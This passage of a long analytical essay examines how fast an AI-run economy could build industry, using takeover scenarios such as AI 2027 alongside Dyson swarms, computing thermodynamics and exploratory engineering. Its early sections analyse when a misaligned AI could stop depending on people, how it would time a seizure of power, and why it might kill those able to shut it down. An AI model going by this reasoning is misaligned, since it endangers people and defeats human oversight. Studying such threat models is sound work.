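| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Likeliest way to keep control from the same start | They grow rich, and a few of them control the AI |
| *AI 2040* | Recommendation | They keep control |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Predicted outcome, illustrative story | They die |
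| *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years* | Plausible nightmare | Most die, and the AI keeps the rest |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Argument about a risk | They lose influence and perhaps their livelihoods |

An implausible building in Clymer's story barely weakens his argument, because he never claimed anyone would build it. The growth rate in *AI 2027* matters more, because *AI 2027* defends that rate and the date of its ending depends on it.

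### How long AIs would need people

An AI that killed everyone too early would soon lose its electricity. People deliver fuel, repair power lines, operate mines and keep chip plants running. How long the AI would have to wait therefore depends on how soon machines could do these jobs and how long it could manage if nobody did them. The times below are rough estimates.

| What people now run | How long an AI could manage if they stopped |
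|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Hours to weeks in most places, though some solar and hydroelectric plants would run much longer |
| Mines and metalworks | Months to years, using stockpiles and scrap |
| Chip plants | Years, using existing chips, but with no growth in computing |

Chip plants are the hardest of these to copy, but an AI could do without them the longest. If a tenth of its chips failed every year, half would still work after six and a half years. Electricity is a more urgent problem, which an AI could reduce by building its own supply in advance. A gigawatt data centre would need about 25 square kilometres of solar panels at a sunny site, plus batteries. The AI would also need robots that could replace broken parts in the data centre and its power supply, and a source of those parts.

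Such an AI could also shorten its dependence by running only a small industrial core of mines, metalworks, machine shops and power plants. It could get plenty of scrap from the world's buildings and vehicles. Like Carl Feynman's self-copying workshops, this core would still need electronics from outside. The AI could scavenge them for a while but would eventually have to make them.

In *AI 2027*, the AI waits to seize power until it no longer needs people. The zones at first depend on human mines and on whatever equipment they can buy from the old economy. By the time they outgrow those sources, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the AIs to have found new deposits and ways to exploit them, perhaps with robots that mine the seabed. One of the last things people sell to the machines is old equipment for scrap. The AI has little reason to hurry, because it could lose everything in a failed attempt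 to seize power, while starting to expand into space a few years late would only slightly reduce what it could eventually reach.

The scenario's numbers support independence by mid-2030 better than they support its shortage of land. If 46 million robots worked nonstop at half a person's pace, they would do as much as 97 million people working 40-hour weeks. Manufacturing employs very roughly 450 million people worldwide, but many of them make food, clothes and household goods. The robots could therefore staff a substantial industrial core if they had the right skills and most of them could move about. If many were fixed machine tools, as the notes suggest, the AI would need people for longer.

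### Kaveh's objection

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, thinks people who write extinction scenarios concentrate on the wrong question. According to *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026), they devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science, trying to prove that superintelligence is possible and could have goals its makers don't share. They then assume it would have countless reasons and ways to kill nearly everyone, and finish with two or three vague paragraphs about how everyone dies. Kaveh has always assumed that machines could surpass people, and he thinks the most important question is whether, how and why such machines would cause extinction.

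He suspects that these authors picture the physical world as something an AI could hack. An AI can copy a program almost instantly, but duplicating the world's supply chains and hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He argues that preparing a coordinated worldwide operation without anyone noticing would be logistically impossible.

Kaveh also rejects the comparison between an AI takeover and a chess game. A spectator can be sure that a much stronger chess player will win without knowing how, but chess has no shipping delays or shortages of material. A brilliant general whose ammunition is on the wrong continent may still lose. Kaveh applies these arguments to *AI 2027*, where the killing happens in 2030 because that is when people get in the way of the machines' construction. If construction is slower, there is no longer a reason for that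 date.

He is right about the balance of the writing. *AI 2027* devotes one paragraph to the killing. It gives more space to construction, including the side box on doubling times and several notes, but far less than it gives to training the AIs. Scott Alexander, a co-author, distinguishes two kinds of obstacle in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, slow AI progress itself. Others, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories, slow AI's effect on the economy. The scenario's argument that smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently applies only to the first kind. To overcome the second, the scenario relies on special economic zones and very fast conversion of factories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) likewise calls for harder thinking about what such construction would take.

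Hauling time depends on what the machines build. A million 100-kilogram robots would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which a single large bulk carrier could move. Ordinary glass solar panels weigh about 11 kilograms per square metre, so covering a million square kilometres would take 11 billion tonnes of them, nearly as much as all the cargo that ships carry in a year. The same area of Binder's plastic film would weigh 100 million tonnes, less than 1% of that cargo. Algae would need hardly any shipping because they would grow in place.

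Kaveh's objection is therefore strongest against scenarios where AIs build something like human industry, with glass panels, heavy factories and fleets of ships. Forecasters can weaken it by replacing these with lighter or self-growing machines, as the fastest estimates of replication do. But nobody has built the lighter machines at scale, or the self-growing ones at all, so those forecasters have to show that an AI could develop them quickly. They can't cite existing factories as evidence that a scenario is plausible if its speed depends on machines that don't yet exist or haven't been built at scale.

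Slow hauling also doesn't justify the "probably ever" in Kaveh's title. An industry that doubled only every five years would still grow a thousandfold in fifty years. The delay could matter enormously because it would give people time to notice and respond, but it doesn't imply that an AI would never finish.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

In *AI 2027* the construction is public from the start. Wall Street pays for it, workers queue to join, and other countries watch with alarm. Kaveh's point about secrecy is therefore a weaker objection to this part of the story than to scenarios that require hidden preparation. An AI might conceal a laboratory or a few small workshops, but satellites would easily detect 25 square kilometres of new solar panels.

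Seeing the construction would help only if people could still stop it. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of keeping control, and the zones open the following year. By then, officials and companies already depend on the AI's advice, so the AI gets permission to build. Anyone who waited to see an unusual number of factories before acting would be too late.

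*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point without assuming a scheming AI. People could lose control while still doing much of the physical work, because control depends on who makes decisions and who can refuse to cooperate. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from slow construction that people would remain in charge, but a weaker one to Kaveh, whose subject is extinction. An AI that ran the government but still needed human electricians would have a strong reason to keep them alive, and the electricians would have leverage if they understood their position and could act together.

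### Side effects, obstacles and survivors

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an indifferent AI would kill people "as a side effect or stepping stone" on the way to other goals. People would die as a side effect only if machines took so much farmland, or released so much waste heat, that people couldn't survive. That would require construction on a planetary scale. If the construction took twenty years, people would see the damage accumulate, so they would die this way only if they had already lost the power to stop it.

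*AI 2027* gives a shortage of land as the AI's reason for removing people. This is its weakest physical assumption, since machines occupying an area the size of Estonia could easily go around everyone. An AI might remove people much earlier, however little land its machines covered, if people could still shut down power stations, launch missiles or build a rival AI. That reason would be strongest while people still had some power, which is also when the AI would be most likely to need their labour.

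An AI could also spare people. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it quite plausible that the AI in their story would care about human welfare to some extent, although it doesn't in the race ending. They add that the AI could leave Earth alone if the planet were special to it, and take material from Mercury and the asteroids. What it built on Earth would then depend on what it valued about people. If it wanted them to live well, it would have to maintain farms, hospitals and homes, or at least Clymer's domes. In the race ending, it keeps genomes and brain scans in a memory bank, which requires no buildings for people.

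## Space settlement, star-sized energy collectors and the search for them

Writers imagined surrounding a star with artificial worlds to house a growing human population before anyone proposed surrounding one with computers. An AI that left Earth alone and took its material from Mercury would be using this older idea, some parts of which are still useful without residents.

### Artificial worlds for living beings

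In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal described globes in space, built mostly from asteroids, that could house several hundred thousand people if Earth became unlivable. *Making Habitable Worlds* (Narasimha, Safonova and Sivaram, 2023) traces the idea to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, in which hollow artificial worlds circle stars that have no planets. Stapledon also imagined a "gauze of light-traps" around every solar system (quoted in the archived Wikipedia article *Dyson sphere*). Unlike the hollow worlds, which are built to be lived in, the light-traps would be useful to anyone or anything that had a use for the power.

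The physicist Freeman Dyson, who acknowledged Stapledon's influence, turned this into a scientific argument in 1960. His paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* assumed that an advanced species would multiply until it ran out of resources, as Thomas Malthus had argued human populations do. In a solar system like ours, the limit would be the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun. At 1% growth a year, population and industry could expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, the planet's material would form a shell two to three metres thick, which Dyson thought could be "comfortably habitable".

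A rigid shell around a star is mechanically impossible, and Dyson later explained that he meant a swarm of separate objects in their own orbits. Writers now call this a Dyson swarm, and often use "Dyson sphere" for any structure that captures most of a star's light. Jupiter would be a poor source of building material because, according to Narasimha and colleagues, only about 13% of it is usable and the rest is hydrogen and helium.

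In Dyson's argument, population creates demand for both energy and living space. Without people, the demand for living space disappears, but machines that multiply or compute could still create demand for energy. Narasimha and colleagues report that Dyson called his population assumption "anthropomorphic". They reject it too, but they keep his need for more living space, which they consider inevitable. Instead of Dyson's structure, they propose using lasers to push planets such as Mars into orbits where people could live.

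The physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) turned space settlement into an engineering proposal in *The Colonization of Space*, promising "pleasant, self-sufficient dwelling places" within two decades. The Public Domain Review's *Space Colony Art from the 1970s* describes these dwellings as cylinders that use mirrors and spin to simulate gravity. A cylinder one kilometre in radius would have to turn about once a minute to match Earth's gravity. O'Neill told Davis (1979) that his motives were "largely humanistic", because he objected to the view that a growing population would have to give up personal freedom.

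In *The Futurist*, O'Neill (1976) planned for colonists to pay for their homes by building solar power satellites for Earth, so the habitats were partly housing for construction workers. If robots built the satellites, Earth could still buy the power, but the habitats would lose their income and would have to attract people who wanted to live there for its own sake. O'Neill expected cities of several million people in orbit between 1990 and 2005, according to *How one scientist's wide-eyed dream of giant space cities was crushed*, but nobody has built one.

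### Counting energy and counting lives

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much energy they use, without considering their inhabitants. In the common modern version, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as the starlight that reaches its planet, a Type II uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III uses that of its galaxy. From today's 20 terawatts, Type I is about 13 doublings away and Type II about 44. At 1% growth a year, reaching Type I would take roughly 900 years and Type II 3,100. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would need about 13 years and 44 years. It could not reach Type III at the same pace, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

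Kardashev's scale only measures how much energy a civilisation uses, and it does not depend on human bodies. Assuming that a civilisation would keep using more energy requires a separate reason, such as population growth or a use for more computing.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) again imagines space filled with people, though they may be simulated rather than biological. He starts from the estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, compared with perhaps 10¹⁰ biological people. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, so every second of delay in settling it loses about 10²⁹ possible simulated lives, or more than 10¹³ biological ones. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible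 should care far more about avoiding extinction than about settling space quickly. On his figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 10 million years.

This argument is about what would be good, not a forecast. It gives a builder who values human lives a reason to surround stars with computers, so an AI that didn't value human lives would need a different reason.

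| Idea | Parts that need people | Parts that need only a use for energy |
|---|---|---|
| Stapledon's worlds | Hollow globes to live in | Light-traps |
| Dyson's biosphere | Population growth, a habitable layer | Dismantling planets, capturing starlight |
| O'Neill's habitats | Air, spin, housing | Solar power satellites |
| Kardashev's scale | None | All of it |
| Bostrom's count | Lives that matter, biological or simulated | Computers around stars |

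### Why colder computing costs less energy

A structure built for computing would suit different temperatures from one built for people. The reason is Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases a bit of information. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, so the memory becomes more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else. It usually leaves the computer as heat. The minimum is

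E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69.

Erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (K), the temperature of a warm room, and at least 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 K. A computer that reached these minimums while running on one gigawatt could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second at 300 K and 10³¹ at 10 K, thirty times as many.

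Refrigeration would cancel the whole saving, because pumping one joule of heat from 10 K into a 300 K room takes at least 29 joules of work. The surroundings therefore have to be cold already, as they are far from a star. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, calculates that an object 100 times as far from the Sun as Earth settles at 28 K, and one 550 times as far settles at 12 K. At 10 K, a swarm around the Sun would be so wide that a signal would take about nine days to cross it.

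Cold computers also need enormous radiators, because cold surfaces give off little heat. A gigawatt computer needs 1.1 square kilometres of radiator at 300 K but about 890,000 at 10 K, nearly the area of Nigeria. Each square metre of the warm radiator supports about 27,000 times as many erasures per second as a square metre of the cold one. Running cold would suit a builder with limited energy and plenty of time, but a builder with little material would run its computers warm, as would one in a hurry, such as a builder in an economy that doubles every year.

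Cooling today's chips to 10 K would not make them thirty times as efficient, because they use thousands of times more energy per bit than Landauer's limit. Computers could also avoid most erasures through reversible computing, which keeps intermediate results and then runs the steps backwards. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that even these machines would have to erase bits to correct errors and create blank memory.

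### Structures designed for computing

Bostrom takes his figure for the computing power of a star from Robert Bradbury, who proposed the "Matrioshka brain". It consists of shells of computers around a star, nested like the Russian dolls it is named after. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

Suppose two shells surround the Sun, the inner one at 1,000 K and the outer one at 300 K. An ideal engine running between the Sun's surface, at 5,800 K, and the inner shell turns 83% of the sunlight into work. The computers turn that work back into heat, so all the power still reaches the outer shell, which can turn 70% of it into work again. The two shells get 1.53 joules of work from each joule of sunlight, against 0.95 for a single shell at 300 K. This extra work is useful mainly if the computers use more energy per erased bit than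 Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum. At that limit, each erasure in the hot shell takes more than three times as much energy as one at 300 K, and the two shells together can erase exactly as many bits as the single shell.

Black holes could supply computers with energy and absorb their waste heat, and neither use requires anyone to live there. Gas falling toward a black hole heats up and can radiate roughly ten times as much energy per kilogram as nuclear fusion releases, which collectors around the hole could capture. A large black hole could absorb waste heat because, as Sandberg and colleagues note, it can be far colder than the background radiation that fills space, which is now at 2.7 K.

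Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that a civilisation might collect resources and then wait for the universe to cool. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ K. Energy saved until then could allow 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as a reason why nobody has seen aliens. The idea assumes that nearly any goal benefits from more computing, and that the civilisation can pause itself so that the wait seems instant, which software could do but people as they are now could not.

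The main rebuttal is that a computer can send its disorder somewhere other than the background radiation. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, use the example of two bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and send the resulting disorder into the colder body until both reach the same temperature. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences, and the number of bits the engine can erase depends on the two bodies rather than the temperature of the sky, so waiting gains nothing.

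On this account, a civilisation would benefit from waiting only after it controlled all the matter within reach and had used up every difference within it. Bennett and colleagues add that even inert matter would be worth taking, because it could be made into containers that trap background radiation for later use. The rebuttal therefore removes the reason to wait and strengthens the reason to expand. It also applies to any project that uses energy, including galaxy-sized works of art.

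Sandberg and colleagues predict that waiting civilisations would suppress natural processes that waste useful energy, such as stars shining into empty space. Astronomers see such stars everywhere, which is some evidence against large numbers of these civilisations nearby.

### Dismantling Mercury and launching probes

The best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm includes no residents. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. They used exploratory engineering, which means reasoning from known physics to technologies that don't exist yet. Their plan is to take Mercury apart, turn it into mirrors around the Sun, and use the collected solar power to launch the probes.

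The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into space, where other machines make it into collectors. The collectors send power back, so mining speeds up. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight becomes useful power;
- a tenth of that power lifts material, at nine megajoules per kilogram;
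- half the material is suitable for collectors;
- making and placing a collector takes five years.

Sunlight near Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors supplies three gigawatts. In five years, that power lifts about 5 million tonnes of material off the planet. Half of the material, at roughly 4 kilograms per square metre, makes some 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six rounds of 670-fold growth are enough to surround the Sun, so the project takes 31 years and 85 days. Most of Mercury is dismantled in the last four years.

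In under three days, a collector in this plan gathers as much energy as it took to make. The calculation includes energy but not the time needed to build the mines, refineries and launchers, which would also have to multiply 670-fold every five years. If the swarm doubled only once a year, it would take about 55 years to complete, and if it doubled every five years, about 280. Armstrong and Sandberg are right that such details hardly matter on a cosmic timescale.

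Heat is a more serious problem. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is a tenth of the energy used, most of the rest becomes heat. The planet's surface would have to be hotter than 10,000 K, about twice as hot as the Sun's, to radiate that heat away in those last four years. The machines could refine the material in space, but the launchers would still heat the ground, so 31 years looks much too short.

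However, builders might not need the planet. Their collectors would weigh about a five-hundredth as much per square metre as Dyson's habitable layer. Garrett assumes a film almost 800 times lighter still, at 5 grams per square metre, which is comparable to existing solar sails. A full swarm of this film at Mercury's distance would weigh about a quarter as much as the asteroid Ceres. The case for dismantling planets is therefore weaker when a structure has little to do besides catch light.

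Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and anything else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a large structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit for the mass is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design. The next table shows how long the launches would take if they used all the swarm's power.

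| Engine for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

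A ship full of human couples with life support and a factory would also count as a replicator, but Armstrong and Sandberg reject it because it would weigh thousands of tons. The "six hours" in their paper's title therefore depends on leaving people out.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan depends mainly on the assumptions that people will eventually be able to build anything nature can and that machines can do any task without human help. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, also gives improved automation as his example of what the plan requires. Armstrong and Sandberg are least sure about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies, which could destroy a fast-moving probe. The 30-gram replicator seems at least as doubtful, because acorns and fruit flies don't have to make computer chips or rockets.

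The plan also needs someone who wants to carry it out. Armstrong and Sandberg first suppose that humanity has a "collective burning desire" to settle the universe, then argue that somebody would try even without one. Their candidates include space enthusiasts, religious groups, people escaping a government, and governments that send "police probes" ahead to stop them. A single AI in full control would have no such factions, so most of these motives would disappear. It might still spread through the universe to survive disasters or to keep other civilisations from settling it first.

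### How much energy would anyone need?

Some astronomers doubt that anybody would build a Dyson swarm. In *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024) examined whether a telescope could find solar panels on an Earth-like planet, since silicon reflects ultraviolet light differently from soil or plants. They simulated a planet 33 light-years away with panels covering 23% of its land, an area the size of Africa. A space telescope with an eight-metre mirror would need several hundred hours to detect the panels, even from a favourable angle.

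They then asked whether a civilisation would ever need that many panels. Research suggests that human well-being stops improving at about 75 gigajoules of energy per person per year. The table uses the output of existing solar farms, about 5.4 watts per square metre of ground, which is roughly a seventh of what Binder expects from his film.

| Energy supplied | Exajoules a year | Share of Earth's land |
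|---|---|---|
| World use in 2022 | 604 | 2.4% |
| 10 billion people living well | 750 | 3% |
| 30 billion people living well | 2,250 | 8.9% |
| The simulated planet | 5,840 | 23% |

If energy use kept growing at its historical 2.6% a year, humanity would reach Type I on the Kardashev scale in 2377. Kopparapu and colleagues see no need for that growth to continue, since even 30 billion people would use less than a thousandth of the Type I level. They suggest that aliens may likewise stop expanding once they live well, and that this could be why nobody has seen a Dyson sphere.

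This is a good answer to Dyson, whose swarm depended on a population that never stopped growing. But it also calculates demand by multiplying the number of people by what each one needs, and a computer that could always use more power has no fixed need comparable to a person's 75 gigajoules. The limit is therefore an anthropocentric assumption when applied to an economy that machines run for their own purposes, and it makes the forecast too low rather than too high. Kopparapu and colleagues recognise that the underlying question is whether life tends to use as much energy as it can or only as much as it needs.

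### What searches have found

However a Dyson swarm uses starlight, nearly all the energy eventually leaves as infrared radiation. Dyson proposed looking for objects as powerful as stars but at only 200 to 300 K, which glow most strongly at a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. Earth's atmosphere lets that radiation through, which made it practical to search for. A complete shell at the distance he chose would settle at about 278 K, just above the freezing point of water, which suits a biosphere.

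Later searches stayed near those temperatures. Richard Carrigan looked for objects between 100 and 600 K in a satellite catalogue of about 250,000 infrared sources, according to Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008). His search produced 17 "ambiguous" candidates, four of them "amusing but still questionable", according to a reader's note on a copy of Dyson's paper. In 2024 Project Hephaistos published a search of five million stars. Garrett reports that follow-up observations suggest dusty background galaxies contaminated many of the project's candidates.

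The most famous candidate was KIC 8462852, a star that dimmed irregularly. Some astronomers suggested that a huge structure was passing in front of it. In 2018, measurements showed that the star dimmed more in blue light than in red, which fine dust would cause but solid panels would not.

No search has confirmed an artificial structure. This is decent evidence against complete warm shells around the stars surveyed, but weak evidence against smaller or colder structures. Garrett argues that by looking only between 100 and 600 K, astronomers have been searching for engineering at the temperatures of habitable planets. Civilisations that mainly compute might prefer the cold. He predicts "Slysh haloes", sparse swarms of computers at about 5 to 28 K that orbit far from their star, named after an astronomer who proposed a similar search in 1985. The star would look normal through an ordinary telescope.

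Cold computers would not be faint, because they would have to radiate all the power they use. A halo 33 light-years away would be detectable if it used about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, or 3.5 million times as much as humanity. At 12 K, it would need thin film with about a fifth of the mass of Ceres. Garrett predicts a broad, smooth glow, which should lack the sharp lines of cold gas clouds and should move across the sky with its star. *If Alien Civilizations Use Hyper-Efficient Computers* (Koberlein, 2026), a news report on the proposal, misdescribes the signal as a single narrow band.

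Surveys of dust around several hundred nearby stars may already contain this signal, but nobody has reanalysed them for it. Even if a reanalysis found nothing, those stars could still host civilisations that use a million times as much energy as humanity.

The astronomer Jason Wright reached a different conclusion in 2023, close to the title of Universe Today's *We Should Be Looking for Small, Hot Dyson Spheres*. He found that if material is scarce, computers should stay close to the star, because doubling the computing rate of a complete shell by making it larger and colder takes sixteen times the mass. Garrett replies that thin film takes little material and that a long-lived civilisation would care more about energy. Both positions depend on what the builders want, not on human comfort. A fast-growing AI economy would probably follow Wright's design first, because it would have more uses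 for material than it could supply.

### Data centres in orbit

Garrett thinks the move to cold computing has "arguably already begun" with orbital data centres, which are groups of solar-powered satellites that carry computer chips and exchange data by light. He reports that proposals such as Project Suncatcher, from Google researchers, have entered engineering development. The main attractions of orbit are uninterrupted sunlight and a cold sky to radiate heat into.

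These satellites would be the first large space structures planned from the start without residents. They need no air, artificial gravity, windows or room for an astronaut to move through. O'Neill's workers would have lived beside the power stations they built, but nobody would live near these satellites, so a broken part would stay broken until a robot could fix it. Their purpose is still human, because the customers are people and companies on Earth.

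However, they are weak evidence for a move toward the cold. Their chips would run about as warm as chips on the ground and use far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit. Their designers also have good reason to keep the radiators warm, because a radiator at 60 °C needs only about two-thirds the area of one at 27 °C, and every square metre has to be launched.

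## Forecasting construction without a human template

Engineers are already designing orbital data centres, so forecasters can work from their plans. But nobody has plans for most of what an AI economy might build, and forecasters can easily default to enlarged versions of things people already own. If they remove the features that only people need, they still won't know what to replace those features with.

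Exploratory engineering, the reasoning from known physics that Armstrong and Sandberg used to plan their Dyson swarm, can help. Exploratory engineers can't build or test anything, so their designs have to rely on well-understood effects and leave wide margins for error, whereas ordinary engineers look for the cheapest design that a workshop can make now. An exploratory design will probably be clumsy, but if it would work, later builders with better tools could do at least as well.

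The best-known example is *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes machines that would assemble products with atomic precision. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler argued that such production systems could double their capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). The physicist Richard Jones, who has proposed a nanotechnology closer to cell biology, writes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that the book contains no errors that would quickly invalidate it, but he treats the difficulty of building such machines as a separate question.

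Many of the designs depend on an unspecified "assembler breakthrough", which harsher critics compare to a cartoon in which a miracle fills the gap in an argument, according to doc.surf's *Exploratory engineering*. They have a point about when the designs could be built. If only a molecular assembler can build a molecular assembler, a sound design for one doesn't explain how to make the first, and after more than thirty years nobody has made one.

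### Studying the technology as well as the AI

In a July 2026 essay in an Epoch AI newsletter, JS Denain and Anson Ho proposed adding explicit assumptions about AI to exploratory engineering. The opinions are their own. They complain that forecasters have studied how capable AI might become but hardly how difficult particular technologies are. Kaveh makes a similar complaint about extinction stories.

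The forecasts Denain and Ho have in mind claim that AI will improve very quickly once it can do AI research, and that enough of these AIs could produce almost any technology within a few years. Denain and Ho find the first claim quite plausible. As an example of the second, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after superhuman AIs start inventing things. This second claim treats a shortage of brilliant workers as the main obstacle. But a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, and few people have tried to estimate how hard a Dyson swarm would be.

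Denain and Ho suggest three steps:

1. Define one technology concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what physical equipment they control. Each might match a human remote worker, for instance, and need one H100, a common AI chip, to run.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

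Forecasters would then vary the assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology takes 10,000 person-years of thought and 20 rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. If the thinking could be divided perfectly among a million AIs, it would take about four days, but the experiments would still take ten years. Making the AIs a hundred times faster would save less than four days. If they designed better experiments and needed only five rounds, the experiments would take two and a half years. If robots could also complete each round in a month, they would take five months. In this example, the total time depends almost entirely on the number and length of the rounds.

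The second step can also reveal physical requirements. If a billion AI engineers each ran on an H100, the chips alone would use about 700 gigawatts, or roughly a fifth of the world's electricity, so a forecast that assumes that many AI engineers also assumes many power stations to supply them.

Denain and Ho know of only one public analysis like the ones they want, Binder's design for a solar power system that doubles in weeks. But Binder assumes decades' worth of engineering progress, and estimates how fast the finished system could multiply, not how long AIs would need to develop it.

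### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | That something cannot happen | How close to the limit anyone will get |
| Existing machines and organisms | That something similar is possible | Whether engineers could adapt it to the job |
| Costed designs | That known means would be enough, and roughly at what cost | Whether builders would find or prefer another way |

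Physical limits are the most certain of these, but they are often too distant to affect a forecast. Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, quotes a calculation by the science writer Adam Becker that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, people will need the output of every star in the observable universe in 3,700 years. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach a physical limit much sooner. After 59 years it would need the output of about 33,000 Suns, roughly ten times the number of stars that light leaving Earth today could have reached by then. Such calculations are a good answer to anyone who thinks growth must never stop, but they barely affect a forecast of ten doublings.

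Drexler made a bolder claim in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." If that were reliable, forecasters could work out future designs from physics alone. But progress often stops well short of a limit because nobody wants to pay for more, which is why airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Different limits can also favor different designs, as with the choice between cold and warm computers.

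Existing examples used in a forecast need to closely match what is being forecast. Denain and Ho accept that fruit flies prove physical things can double in days, but consider this weak evidence about AI because someone else could choose elephants, whose herds take at least ten years to double. Binder's use of human workers as evidence for humanoid robots is much stronger because the two are so similar.

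A costed design is more directly useful, since other engineers can check each part and change the numbers. But it may leave out a necessary part or depend on a component that nobody has tested.

None of this evidence can show what an AI would choose to build. Binder's design suggests that an AI could cover a desert with plastic film, but the AI might prefer nuclear power, move its industry into space, or stop at a few square kilometres because it needed no more to achieve its goal.

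### Can anyone model a superintelligence?

Denain and Ho argue that forecasters can study an AI less capable than a superintelligence. They are responding to a common objection that people can't predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves, and that its abilities might be uneven in unexpected ways. Suppose forecasters could show that a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years. A billion much smarter AIs could surely do it too, even if nobody knew how to model them.

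The result for expert-level AIs would therefore be a minimum for more capable ones. This is convincing as long as the smarter AIs have the same equipment, are just as numerous and are no worse at anything the job requires. But an AI could surpass every mathematician and still be poor at diagnosing a faulty pump. Smarter AIs might also each need more computing power, so fewer could run at once.

The abilities of expert-level AIs are only a lower bound on what advanced AI could do, so even if a billion of them could not develop nanotechnology in ten years, smarter ones might. Denain and Ho think a negative result would at least help identify which abilities people actually disagree about.

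The larger problem is that a floor on ability doesn't predict aims or designs. A grandmaster could play any move a beginner would, but usually plays a different one. Likewise, a superintelligence that could build Binder's solar panels might know of a better power source or have no use for that much power. The floor can help a forecaster estimate when a huge build-out would become possible, but arguing that it would happen requires evidence about the AI's aims, or about the people and rivals who influence it.

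### How well have long-range forecasts done?

Exploratory engineering has had some real successes. In 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could go fast enough for space travel. His equation is

v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after burning its fuel. Escaping Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen produce exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh 12 times as much at launch as when its fuel is gone, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up. Gunpowder produces exhaust at only about 1 kilometre per second, which raises the ratio to about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky was right to reject gunpowder, although better solid fuels have since launched satellites.

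Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in 1945, about 19 years early. Three of them, high above the equator, would each stay over the same spot and together relay signals to nearly the whole world. He was right about the orbit, but he imagined crewed space stations resupplied by rockets. The crew could have replaced burnt-out vacuum tubes, but transistors made that unnecessary. Clarke's physics was therefore a much better guide to what the satellites could do than to what they would look like.

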